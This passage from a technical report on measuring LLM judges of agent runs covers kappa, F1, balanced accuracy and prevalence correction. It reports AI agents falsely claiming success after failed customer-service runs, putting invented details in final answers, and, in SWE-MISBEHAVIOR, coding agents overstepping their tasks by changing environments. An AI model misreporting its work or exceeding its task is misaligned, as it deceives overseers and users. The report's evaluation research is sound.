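| Strict | 8 | 3 | 12 | 73% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Informative and Strict both have a kappa of exactly 23/48, but four fifths of Informative's errors are false successes, while four fifths of Strict's are missed successes. If Strict correctly predicted 9 successes and falsely predicted 4, its F1 would equal Informative's. Strict makes fewer errors overall but also correctly predicts fewer successes, and these two differences can cancel out in either kappa or F1.

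Published judges form similar pairs. These counts follow from the precision and recall that Subramanian reports for the 292 AgentRewardBench runs in the previous section:

| Judge | False successes | Missed successes | F1 | Kappa | Runs called successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 6 | 42 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 19% |
| DReX v2.0 | 35 | 27 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 14 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 25% |
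| Kev-4B | 43 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 42% |

Opus 5.5 and DReX v2.0 (a decision model, like Kev-4B) have the same F1, but DReX v2.0 makes almost six times as many false success predictions. GPT-5.6 and Kev-4B have the same kappa, but one mostly predicts false successes and the other mostly misses real ones.

### What each error costs

The better judge depends on what someone does with the verdicts. For the 200 runs, the consequences are:

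| Use | Informative | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent on the runs called successes | 35 runs, 20 of them failures | 11 runs, 3 of them failures |
| Report the agent's success rate (true rate 10%) | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Have a person read only the runs called successes | 35 to read, 5 successes never seen | 11 to read, 12 successes never seen |
| Have a person read only the runs called failures | 165 to read, 20 failures never seen | 189 to read, 3 failures never seen |

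When a researcher trains an agent on its own successful runs, a false success adds a failed run to the examples it imitates, while a missed success only makes the training set smaller. For this reason, *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses precision as its main score and treats recall as secondary. That is sensible if new runs are easy to collect. On a very hard benchmark, though, losing 12 of 20 successes may be worse than having to remove 20 failures from a set of 35 runs labeled successful.

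Some evidence suggests that false successes also do more harm when verdicts serve as rewards. Wang and colleagues trained a small phone agent with several judges as the source of reward. Two of the judges were equally accurate (88.8%), but one had a precision of 93.7% and the other 80.2%. At the best checkpoint of each training run, the agent trained with the more precise judge had a success rate of 42.6% on the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the other agent. At the final checkpoint, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

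A judge's F1 was a good guide to how well it ranked agents, but its precision was not. The same researchers tested 30 judges, each a combination of judging method and model, and compared their rankings of agents with the ranking from human labels. The rank correlation between a judge's score and its agreement with the human ranking was 0.90 for F1 and 0.00 for precision. A very precise judge can still miss many successes, and it may miss more of them for some agents than for others. About half of these phone runs succeeded, so the result may not apply to collections where successes are rare.

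When a person reviews the runs, which error is worse depends on which runs they never open. A researcher looking for rare successes will probably read the runs predicted to be successes, so a missed success is lost for good, while a false one wastes a few minutes. A company that runs a customer-service agent is more likely to check the predicted failures. A false success is then the worse error, because nobody looks at the case again until the customer complains.

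A judge can also abstain and leave the run to a person. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that inspects files, databases and the screen after an agent has finished, and abstains if the evidence doesn't settle whether the agent succeeded. On OSWorld it gave a verdict on 78% of runs and was right on 88.7% of those. If abstentions count as failure verdicts, it labelled 14% of failures as successes, compared with 28% for an ordinary judge that looked at screenshots. Its recall was 71%, four points lower than the screenshot judge's.

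### AgentRewardBench and its re-test

AgentRewardBench was the first large test of judges on web agents. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, and six experts labelled each run as a success or a failure. When a second expert also labelled a run, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

All 12 language-model judges had a precision below 70%, so more than three in ten of each judge's success verdicts were wrong. GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page had the highest precision, 69.8%, and a recall of 83.1%. Every judge's recall was higher than its precision, ranging from 71% to 90%, so the judges were lenient and reported false successes more often than they missed real ones.

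Many of the false successes happened because the judge believed the agent. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a page instead of the second row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

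By contrast, the benchmarks' own rules missed successes more often than they reported false ones. These rules are small programs that check, for example, whether the agent's answer matches a stored string. Their precision was 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but their recall was only 55.9%. One rule, whose stored answer was "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence naming the park. The rules' F1 of 0.67 is close to the 0.64 of NNetNav, a judge with a precision of 52.5% and a recall of 82.4%.

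Subramanian's 2026 re-test used newer models on a subset of these runs. The four generative judges, which write out their answers, had a precision of 77% to 89% and a recall of 35% to 65%. All four exceeded 70% precision, which no judge had reached in 2025, and all four now had more missed successes than false successes. The precision figures show clear progress, but they don't account for missed successes. Haiku 5.5 had a precision of 89% and still missed about two thirds of the successes.

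The change may also have causes other than newer models. The judges in the re-test saw no screenshots, read a shortened version of the final page, and gave a probability of success, which Subramanian converted to a verdict using a cutoff of 0.5. The 14 decision models received the same material, and their precision ranged from 59% to 88% and their recall from 48% to 89%, so a judge given this material is not necessarily strict.

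### When the labels miss real successes

In a false success, a judge passes a run that was labeled a failure, but sometimes the label is wrong. The rule-based checks show how much this can matter. For every 100 runs that the experts called successes, the rules passed about 56 of those runs, plus about 11 that the experts called failures.

Suppose that a judge agrees with the experts on every run, but a researcher scores it against the rules. The judge would appear to make 44 false success verdicts and miss 11 successes, which gives it a precision of 56% and a recall of 84%. NNetNav, the least precise judge in the study, had almost the same scores against the experts, so a researcher with only the rules as labels couldn't tell a perfect judge from a poor one. A judge that copied the rules' mistakes, such as rejecting the full sentence about the national park, would score 100% on both precision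 and recall.

The same doubt applies to any test that takes its labels from automatic checks. Sun and colleagues used such labels for three benchmarks, including ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific desktop software. The published rates for ScienceBoard match a set of 169 runs, 40 of which passed the check. The screenshot judge labelled 56 runs as successes, but 32 of those had failed the check, so the judge's precision was 42.9%. Some of the 32 may be real successes that the check missed, in which case the precision would be higher.

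Reading those 32 runs would settle the matter with a fifth of the work of relabelling everything. Whoever reads them should also read the 16 runs that passed the check but that the judge called failures. Otherwise the corrections can only go in the judge's favour. Neither group includes runs on which the judge and the check made the same mistake, so it also helps to read a random sample of the runs on which they agreed.

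### The same instructions, opposite errors

The direction of a judge's errors can depend on the language model more than on the method. Wang and colleagues took five published methods for judging phone agents and ran each of them with two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For each model they then picked out the runs that at least four of the five methods had misjudged:

| Model | Missed successes | False successes |
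|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7 | 71 |

These figures leave out every run that only one, two or three methods got wrong, so they are not overall error rates. They show errors that persisted across quite different methods. Only 22 runs appear in both rows, so most of the errors came from the model rather than from runs that are hard for every model.

The causes of the errors also differed. With GPT-5-mini, the judges most often relied on the last screenshot and overlooked that the agent had completed the task earlier in the run. With Qwen, they mostly accepted runs that had broken a condition in the instruction, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or had done only part of the task. Telling a judge to be stricter would probably help Qwen and make GPT-5-mini worse. A developer who saw only that both had an accuracy in the eighties could not tell which one to make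 stricter.

### Agents that claim success

An agent's own report that it has finished is also a judgement of whether the run succeeded, and its errors are mostly false successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming that the agent had done what the customer asked. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't help or transferred the customer, and the remaining 361 were unclear. Advani sorted the runs using text patterns, which agreed with a person's reading in 91.5% of 200 sampled runs.

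The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% to 79% across the models. It also varied by domain, with 45% for airline tasks, 47% for retail and only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer can check for itself whether the problem is solved. An independent check may discourage false claims, but one domain is too little evidence to establish that.

These percentages are shares of failed runs, not of claims of success. More than four fifths of the τ²-bench runs succeeded, so if the agents claimed success after every successful run, only about 7% of their claims would be false. If 10% of runs succeeded and the agents claimed success at the same rates after successful and failed runs, about three quarters of their claims would be false.

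Advani found a higher share on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure also leaves out two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" every time they finished, just as All-success would.

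Confident claims mislead other judges too. On τ²-bench, language-model judges gave runs containing phrases such as "successfully" completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs without them, whatever the outcome. As mentioned earlier, no judge's ROC-AUC exceeded 0.65 in this test, even with the full task specification, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When each could flag the same number of runs for a person to read, the simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. Unlike a language-model judge, however, they need labelled runs from the same benchmark.

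One defence against false successes is to hide the agent's final answer from the judge. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this with their judge, WebJudge, in *An Illusion of Progress?*, because the answer often contained invented details.

Another is to let the agent check its work before it reports. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies every step. They can run Lean as often as their budget allows, so they can check most of what the grader will test. The grader also confirms that the agent proved the original statement without changing its definitions, so a proof that passes in the agent's workspace can still fail. A claim of success after a clean check is much better evidence than a polite closing message, but someone still has to confirm that the agent ran the check on the right statement.

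### Correcting a judged success rate

When a researcher uses a judge to measure how often an agent succeeds, the two kinds of error push the result in opposite directions. The share of runs that the judge calls successes consists of the successes it recognises and the failures it mistakes for successes:

judged rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

For Informative this is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.111, or 17.5%. More than half of that comes from failed runs. In counts, the distortion is simply

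judged rate − p = (false successes − missed successes) ÷ N

A judge that makes many errors can therefore still report an accurate success rate. Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of runs, but its success rates differed from theirs by only 3.8 percentage points on average. On the AgentRewardBench subset, DReX v2.0 made 62 errors and Opus 5.5 made 48, yet the success rate DReX v2.0 would report, 34%, is closer to the true 32% than the 19% Opus 5.5 would report.

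When successes are rare, false successes and missed successes seldom cancel out, because there are many more failures than successes to misjudge. Informative misses five successes, so its judged success rate would be right only if it also judged exactly five failures to be successes. That would require a specificity of 97%.

On the WebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, both the judge and the rules gave distorted rates:

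| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every agent's success rate, and the rules underestimated it. Yet both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. So agreement between an automatic check and a judge is weak evidence for a ranking, even when the two usually err in opposite directions.

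If someone has measured the judge's recall and specificity on labelled runs, the formula for the judged rate can be solved for p:

estimated p = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For Informative it gives

(0.175 + 0.889 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.889 − 1) = 0.064 ÷ 0.639 = 0.10

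For Strict, whose judged rate is 5.5%, the correction also gives 10%. On the labelled runs, this is only algebra, since the success rate is already known. The correction is useful for new runs without labels. If Informative classified 150 of 1,000 new runs as successes, the estimated success rate would be 6.1%. The correction can't identify which of the 150 are real successes, so it helps with reporting a rate but not with filtering training data or choosing runs to review.

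When successes are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. With a judged rate of 17.5%, a specificity three points higher than measured would raise the estimate from 10% to 14%, and one three points lower would reduce it to 6%. The same change in recall moves it by about half a point. The estimate can also be negative. If Informative labeled only 80 of the 1,000 runs as successes, the estimate would be −5%, because its measured rate of mistakes on failures would produce more than 80 success labels even if every run had failed. Chance could explain this, or the judge may behave differently on the new runs, as can happen when they come from a different agent.

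Errors in the labels also carry over into the correction. If the researcher measured recall and specificity against rules that miss 44% of successes, the correction estimates the success rate that those rules would give, not the one that experts would find.

The correction doesn't work for All-fail, because its judged rate is 0 whether the agent succeeds on 1% of runs or 90%. With a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, the numerator and denominator are both 0 + 1 − 1, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The denominator is also zero for All-success and for any judge that guesses at random, because their recall and specificity add up to 1.

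Near-all-fail is close to that point. Its recall of 5% and specificity of 99.4% give a denominator of 0.044, so the formula multiplies any fluctuation in the judged rate by more than 22. Two success verdicts in 200 runs give an estimated success rate of 10%, while three give 21% and one gives slightly less than zero.

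## Check how the scores move when the success rate changes

Informative finds 75% of successes and recognises 89% of failures. If it keeps both rates on collections with different success rates, its other scores change considerably:

| Success rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | All-success's F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.4% | 98% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 81.9% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
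| 20% | 86.1% | 63% | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 43% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 88.2% | 26% | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 2% | 88.6% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

As successes get rarer, accuracy rises slightly while precision falls from 98% to 12%. Kappa is highest when successes and failures are roughly equal in number, and falls as either becomes rare. On the Landis and Koch scale, the same judge's agreement with the labels is "substantial" at a success rate of 50%, "moderate" at 10% and "slight" at 2%.

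The fall in precision follows from a short rule about odds:

odds of success after a success verdict = odds before × recall ÷ (1 − specificity)

For Informative, the multiplier is 0.75 ÷ 0.111, or 6.75. At a success rate of 10%, the odds of success before the verdict are 1 to 9, and a success verdict raises them to 0.75 to 1, a precision of 43%. At 2%, the verdict raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 0.14 to 1, a precision of 12%. Most success verdicts would be right at that rate only if the multiplier exceeded 49. A judge with 75% recall would reach that multiplier by mistaking fewer than about 1.5% of failures for successes.

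Kappa falls because a judge can exceed chance agreement by only a little when successes are rare. At a success rate of 50%, Informative's accuracy is 32 points above expected agreement, and a perfect judge's would be 50 points above. At 2%, the figures are 2.5 and 13.9 points. Informative still labels 11% of failures as successes, and with 49 failures for every success, those errors cancel most of what it gains by finding successes.

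### What can be compared across benchmarks

If two judges read the same runs, the success rate is the same for both, so you can compare them on any of these scores. Across two collections of runs, a difference in accuracy, precision, F1 or kappa may come entirely from a difference in success rates. Recall, specificity and ROC-AUC are safer to compare across collections because they do not depend on the mix of successes and failures.

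A difference in success rate can change which of two judges has the higher kappa. Suppose one paper reports a kappa of 0.48 for a judge on a benchmark where 10% of runs succeed, and another reports 0.60 for a different judge on a benchmark where half succeed. If the first judge is the Informative predictor, its kappa would be 0.64 at a success rate of 50%, which is higher than the second judge's.

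A reader who knows a predictor's recall and specificity can recalculate every score in the table for any success rate. This is especially useful when researchers have balanced a test set by collecting equal numbers of successes and failures. Informative's precision on such a set is 87%, but on a benchmark with a 2% success rate, seven out of eight of its success verdicts are wrong.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

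Two raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a kappa near zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. If both raters use the same label for almost every case, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%. Observed agreement can then exceed it only slightly, and a few disagreements are enough to erase the difference.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. It tests whether coding agents overstep their tasks, for example by installing packages nobody asked for or by repeating a failing command. Three people labelled 200 runs by majority vote, and three language models answered the same questions. Violations are rare here, so the baseline to beat is always answering "no violation".

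On two of the questions, every kappa was between −0.02 and 0.01, although agreement reached 98%. If the published agreement and kappa figures cover the same 200 runs, only one set of counts fits each question. The last two columns give those counts:

| Violation | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Runs flagged | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the environment | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 14 | 0 of 1 |
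| Changed the environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Changed the environment | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 51 | 0 of 1 |
| Used excessive resources | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Used excessive resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Used excessive resources | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 105 | 2 of 3 |

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero values largely to the paradox, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Even if Gemini had found the one environment violation, its kappa would have been only about 0.12 with the same 13 or 14 false alarms. One violation is also far too few to measure how well a judge finds violations.

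But in this case the low kappas do reflect poor judging. Always answering "no violation" would have agreed with people on 99.5% of runs for the first question and 98.5% for the second, more than any of the three models did. Gemini flagged 24 runs across the two questions, and people had flagged none of them for the same violation. Do and colleagues chose Gemini for their main results, which include environment violations in up to 53% of one agent's runs. Gemini's 92.5% agreement with people does little to support that figure, because Gemini reported 14 violations in the labelled sample and people found only one.

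Kappa was informative on a third question, whether the agent had read the files it needed. Claude (kappa 0.08) and DeepSeek (kappa −0.01) each agreed with people on 85.0% of runs, while Gemini (kappa 0.85) agreed on 96.5%. Roughly 86% of the human labels were the same, so Claude and DeepSeek did no better than a judge that always gave the more common label, and Gemini did much better.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) defend correcting agreement for chance. They tested whether each of six models gave the same verdicts on the same answers in English and in five translations. They acknowledge that skewed labels can lower kappa and similar measures even when verdicts usually match, but they interpret high agreement with a low chance-corrected score as a sign that one label dominates, not that the judge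 is reliable.

Command-A and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged whether an answer refused the user's request. For questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, the verdict was almost always "no". Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time and Gemini's 99.88%, but their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters, were 0.00 and 0.86. Gemini must mostly have repeated its few "yes" verdicts when it read the same answer in another language, while Command-A did not. The difference is real but based on only a handful of verdicts.

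### The case for balanced accuracy

*Balanced Accuracy* argues that kappa is unsuitable for testing a judge against known labels. Kappa measures how consistently two raters label the same items. According to the paper, if one rater is known to be right, what matters is the judge's accuracy, and correcting for chance is irrelevant. The paper adds that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge recognises that class well.

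The proposed replacement is Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden published in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = recall + specificity − 1

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1:

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) ÷ 2

Informative has a J of 0.64 and a balanced accuracy of 0.82 in every row of the first table. All-fail and All-success have a J of 0. Swapping the positive class changes neither J nor balanced accuracy. A judge's J equals the kappa it would have at a success rate of 50%.

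J has a direct use when researchers compare two agents. If a judge has the same recall and specificity for both,

difference in judged success rates = J × true difference

Informative would judge 17.5% of runs successful for an agent with a true success rate of 10%, and 30.3% for an agent with a true rate of 30%. The true 20-point gap between the agents shrinks to 12.8 points. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the gap.

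In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges and five models, picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models 75.2% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation did not include kappa. It drew recall and specificity at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be different among judges that people would actually consider.

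Accuracy needs some correction for chance even when the labels are perfectly known, because always predicting "fail" is 90% accurate without using any information about the runs. J also corrects for chance, by subtracting 1 so that every constant answer scores 0. The better objection to kappa is that its value changes with the success rate, not that it corrects for chance.

### What balanced accuracy hides

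A score that ignores the success rate does not measure what share of success verdicts are right. At a success rate of 2%, Informative still has a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but only 12% of its success verdicts are right. A judge with a recall of 65% and a specificity of 98.9% has the same balanced accuracy, but 54% of its success verdicts would be right. Someone who uses the verdicts to select training examples is better off with the second judge.

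Two judges with equal values of J can also differ in how well they detect an improvement between agents, because false successes add noise to the judged success rate. At success rates near 2%, the judge with 98.9% specificity would need less than a quarter as many runs as Informative to detect the same small improvement with the same reliability.

One of the paper's own examples shows the trade-off. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contained one:

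| | Violations found | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 32% | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 41% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

*Balanced Accuracy* calls A the better judge and treats it as a mistake that accuracy, F1 and macro F1 rank B higher. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, also ranks B higher. A finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and advises readers to look at the full table of counts.

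The Matthews correlation coefficient is another common single score. It is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels when both are coded as 1 and 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TN (true negatives) is the number of correctly predicted failures. For Informative, the coefficient is 0.50, close to its kappa. It also depends on the success rate, falling from 0.65 at 50% to 0.27 at 2%. For All-fail and All-success it is 0 ÷ 0, because correlation is undefined when the verdict never varies. Scikit-learn's function returns 0 in that case, so the counts behind a coefficient of exactly 0 are worth checking.

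### Repairs that reward All-fail again

Some researchers avoid the paradox by changing how kappa estimates chance agreement. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets expected agreement at 50%, whatever labels the raters use:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, AC1, in 2008. For two raters and two labels, it estimates chance agreement as 2 × m × (1 − m), where m is the average share of cases that the raters call successes. This estimate is 50% when the labels are evenly split and approaches zero when one label dominates, whereas kappa's expected agreement approaches 100%.

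For the four judges on the 200 runs, the scores are:

| Judge | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | MCC | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-fail | 0 | 0.50 | undefined | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Near-all-fail | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Informative | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| All-success | 0 | 0.50 | undefined | −0.80 | −0.78 |

All-fail beats Informative on both PABAK and AC1. PABAK is accuracy on a different scale, so it always ranks judges in the same order as accuracy. If only 1% of runs succeeded, All-fail would have a PABAK of 0.98 and an AC1 of 0.99. Like accuracy, both measures can therefore give a high score to a judge that always predicts failure, a fault that kappa exposes.

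Both measures indicate how often a second rater would give the same label on a collection with this mix of classes. This can be useful when people have read every case carefully and someone wants to know whether one person's labels would be enough. However, neither measure can show that the raters recognise the rare class.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because kappa is known to drop sharply when labels are skewed. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of answers that were meant to differ only in their citations. They agreed on 92.0% of pairs, giving a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92.

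The annotators agreed on 184 pairs, and they labeled 183 of those equivalent. If each of the 16 disagreements was between "equivalent" and some other label, kappa would be about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues needed a set of equivalent pairs, so the 183 agreements are still useful to them even if kappa is low. But the annotators agreed only once that a pair was not equivalent, so the high AC1 does not show that they would reliably notice such pairs.

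Skewed labels do not always lower kappa. In another set of 100 pairs, 91 received one verdict, but the same two annotators agreed on every pair, including the other nine, so kappa would be 1.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports both kappa and AC1 for two language models that classified research papers by whether AI safety or ethics was a real aim or only a side note. The models agreed on 85% of papers, with a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.79. Silva and Oduro point out that much of this agreement could arise by chance because 77% of papers passed the check, and they describe AC1 as robust to this problem.

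A second model that passed every paper would have an AC1 of about 0.7 and a kappa of 0, so an AC1 of 0.79 is less reassuring than it looks. A human review of 34 papers on which the two models disagreed is better evidence, and it supported the study's main model on 29. Silva and Oduro still call this the weakest of the study's labels, and kappa shows that weakness more clearly than AC1 does.

### Recall and specificity can change too

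All the calculations for different success rates assume that recall and specificity stay fixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li tested this assumption on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All of them used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, though not always the same version, and most used different language models. Three judges read the issue and the agent's patch for each of 250 tasks, and the project's tests supplied the labels. The agents' success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

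Neither the judges nor their instructions changed, but the share of failed patches they accepted varied enormously between agents:

| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range over the 35 agents | Correct patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

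Gemini's specificity was 92.5% for one agent and 5% for another. At its median recall of about 90%, its balanced accuracy would be 0.91 for the first agent and 0.48 for the second, which is slightly worse than guessing. The extremes are uncertain because some agents had few failed patches, but chance does not explain the pattern.

The judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents. To rule out that strong and weak agents failed at different tasks, Li compared failed patches for the same issue. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how readily the judges accepted its failures averaged 0.82. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so J fell. Eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands, gave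 the same result on the same issues.

A success rate and a judge's specificity can therefore change together. Suppose Informative's specificity is 89% for a weak agent that succeeds on 10% of runs, but 70% for a strong agent that succeeds on half. Informative's kappa would be 0.48 for the weak agent and 0.45 for the strong one. In the table at the start of this section, kappa rises to 0.64 because only the success rate changes.

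A judge's errors also depend on the task, and the effect differed between benchmarks. On AgentRewardBench, language-model judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had. On SWE-bench, they accepted fewer failures on issues that more agents had solved, although Li had predicted the same pattern as on AgentRewardBench. A researcher therefore can't assume that easier tasks will shift a judge's errors in a particular direction.

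These shifts are a serious problem when you correct a judged success rate using recall and specificity measured on another agent. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any change in the judge's errors. Li compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions, using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score. The average error in the estimated improvement rose from 3.8 points without the correction to 19.5 points with it.

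The judges were more reliable for broad rankings than for close comparisons. Their rankings of the 35 agents had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the tests. When Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 4, all three judges' scores showed a clear improvement of 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 8.9.

Wrong labels may account for some of the pattern. If the tests reject some correct patches, and strong agents write more of these patches, a judge that accepts them will seem too lenient towards strong agents. Li used another language model to check a sample of the labels, but independent human review of the patches was still pending. The judges saw only the final patch, so their errors might vary less if they could read the whole run.

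A judge's recall and specificity may not hold for agents or tasks other than those on which they were measured. Unless someone has shown that the judge's errors are stable, a researcher who changes the agent or the tasks should label a sample of the new runs and measure both rates again. To compare two versions of an agent, Li recommends labelling both versions' current runs on the same tasks. With 80 tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the human or test labels narrowed the interval around the estimated improvement by only 5%.

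## Check that the judge does more than recognise hard tasks

Another trivial predictor, which this report calls Task-rate, gives every run of a task the same score, the agent's success rate on that task. It uses slightly more information than All-fail. Like any task-only predictor, it can't tell one run of a task from another, but it can do well on every measure described so far.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two issues from the Django software project. One agent attempted each issue ten times, solving one issue nine times and the other once. Task-rate gives a score of 0.9 to every run of the easier issue and 0.1 to every run of the harder one. With a threshold of 0.5, it produces this table:

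| | Label: success | Label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task-rate: success (easier issue) | 9 | 1 |
| Task-rate: failure (harder issue) | 1 | 9 |

Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy are all 0.90, and kappa is 0.80. ROC-AUC compares each of the 10 successes with each of the 10 failures, which gives 100 pairs. Task-rate orders 81 pairs correctly because the success is on the easier issue and the failure is on the harder one. It orders one pair wrongly because the reverse is true. In the other 18 pairs, the success and the failure are on the same issue, so they tie and each pair counts as half. ROC-AUC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90.

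The problem appears only when you score each issue separately. Task-rate then makes the same predictions as All-success on the easier issue and All-fail on the harder one, so its kappa is 0 and its ROC-AUC is 0.5 on each. Comparing its combined scores with the constant baselines doesn't reveal this, because Task-rate easily beats both.

The same can happen when successes are rare. Suppose the 200 runs from the earlier sections were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the agent succeeded nine times on each of two tasks, once on each of two others and never on the remaining 16. Task-rate would have an F1 of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.89, while Informative, which reads the runs, would have 0.55 and 0.48.

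### Compare runs of the same task

The remedy is to compare each successful run only with failed runs of the same task by the same agent:

1. Keep the tasks with mixed outcomes, meaning at least one success and one failure.
2. Calculate ROC-AUC separately for each of these tasks.
3. Average the results.

The average can give every task equal weight or weight each task by its number of success–failure pairs. With s successes and f failures on a task, the weighted version is

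within-task ROC-AUC = sum of (s × f × the task's ROC-AUC) ÷ sum of (s × f)

A task with five successes in ten runs has 25 pairs of a success and a failure, while a task with one success in ten has nine, so the weighted average counts the first task almost three times as much. The calculation also works for a judge that gives only verdicts. Any predictor that gives every run of a task the same score gets exactly 0.5.

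The usual ROC-AUC, calculated over all runs together, is called pooled. It combines two kinds of comparison:

pooled ROC-AUC = w × within-task ROC-AUC + (1 − w) × cross-task ROC-AUC

w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task, and the within-task figure is the weighted one. In the Django example w is 18%, but w shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten runs each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was only 0.07%. Raising a judge's within-task ROC-AUC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 there would add about 0.0003 to its pooled score if its cross-task comparisons stayed the same.

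With only one run per task, w is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a pooled score alone then can't show that a judge learned anything from the run. The researcher can still check whether the judge predicts better than a good task-only predictor.

For the task-rate baseline, a researcher may estimate each run's score from the task's other runs, so that the score doesn't use the outcome it is meant to predict. On the easier Django issue, each successful run then gets 8/9 and the failed run gets 9/9. The failed run ranks first, so the within-task ROC-AUC is 0. This happens only because each run's own outcome is left out, so Bulut uses 0.5 as the reference for a judge with no information about the run.

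### When few tasks have mixed outcomes

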